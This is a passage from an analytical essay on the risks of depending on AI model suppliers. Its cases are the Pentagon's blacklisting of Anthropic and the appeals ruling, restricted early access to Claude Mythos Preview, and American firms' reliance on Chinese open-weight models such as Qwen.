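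On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under another law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that restrictions on a model could cause military operations to fail. Anthropic maintained that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

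Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. For now, contractors must keep Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems but can use it for unrelated work. The industry association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what else might count as a supply chain risk.

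Both Anthropic and the Pentagon could walk away, but doing so caused problems for both. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon had to replace a tool it was already using for classified work. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that, six months after the removal order, the Pentagon was still moving that work to other suppliers and was due to finish by October. A contractor that had built Claude into a Pentagon system had to remove it, despite having no say in the dispute.

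The dispute had nothing to do with which model was best, so a contractor that had estimated *h* from changes in the rankings would have left out the risk that forced it to switch. A better estimate would include the chance that an important customer, a regulator or the supplier ends the arrangement.

### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Sometimes a supplier decides who may join a coalition. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its bug-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, to give them a head start on attackers. The partners included Microsoft, Apple and Google. Google competes directly with Anthropic, so under the Unix theory it should have been reluctant to join, but a flaw in widely used software threatens rivals equally.

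A partner could leave at little cost, because it would keep the repairs it had already made.

The advantage of being inside shrank quickly. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Three months later, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu opened another route. A report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cites an American AI developer's finding that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview.

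Outsiders therefore waited about two months for most uses and five for unrestricted hacking ability. That head start is valuable to a company that uses it to repair its software, but it would not justify a long exclusive contract with the supplier.

### American firms and Chinese open-weight models

The House chairmen, both Republicans, were mainly concerned about American companies' growing dependence on Chinese models. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes what two of the companies told them. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one.

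In the investment formula, *v* is zero. A developer that earns nothing from Airbnb has no reason to build anything specifically for Airbnb. It also has little leverage over Airbnb, which already has the files.

The developer does control future versions. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees see a deliberate plan to sell cheaply now and profit from dependence later, much like the pricing pattern that Farrell and Klemperer describe. Open weights limit such a plan because nobody can raise the price of a version that users already have, though that version will fall further behind each year.

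The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's experience supports a milder warning. It estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but this did not apply to its other Chinese models. AI models are in one respect harder to remove than phone equipment, because anyone can adapt and rename them, so a company may not know that a product it bought contains one.

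American companies can stop using Chinese models voluntarily at any time, but they may be forced to stop by a deadline they didn't choose. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar these models from federal contract work. A ban would put federal contractors in the same position as the Pentagon contractors who used Claude. If the government again allowed 180 days, a contractor that needed six months to replace one embedded model would only just finish in time. A contractor with two such models and one team of engineers would miss the deadline unless it had started work on a replacement before the order.
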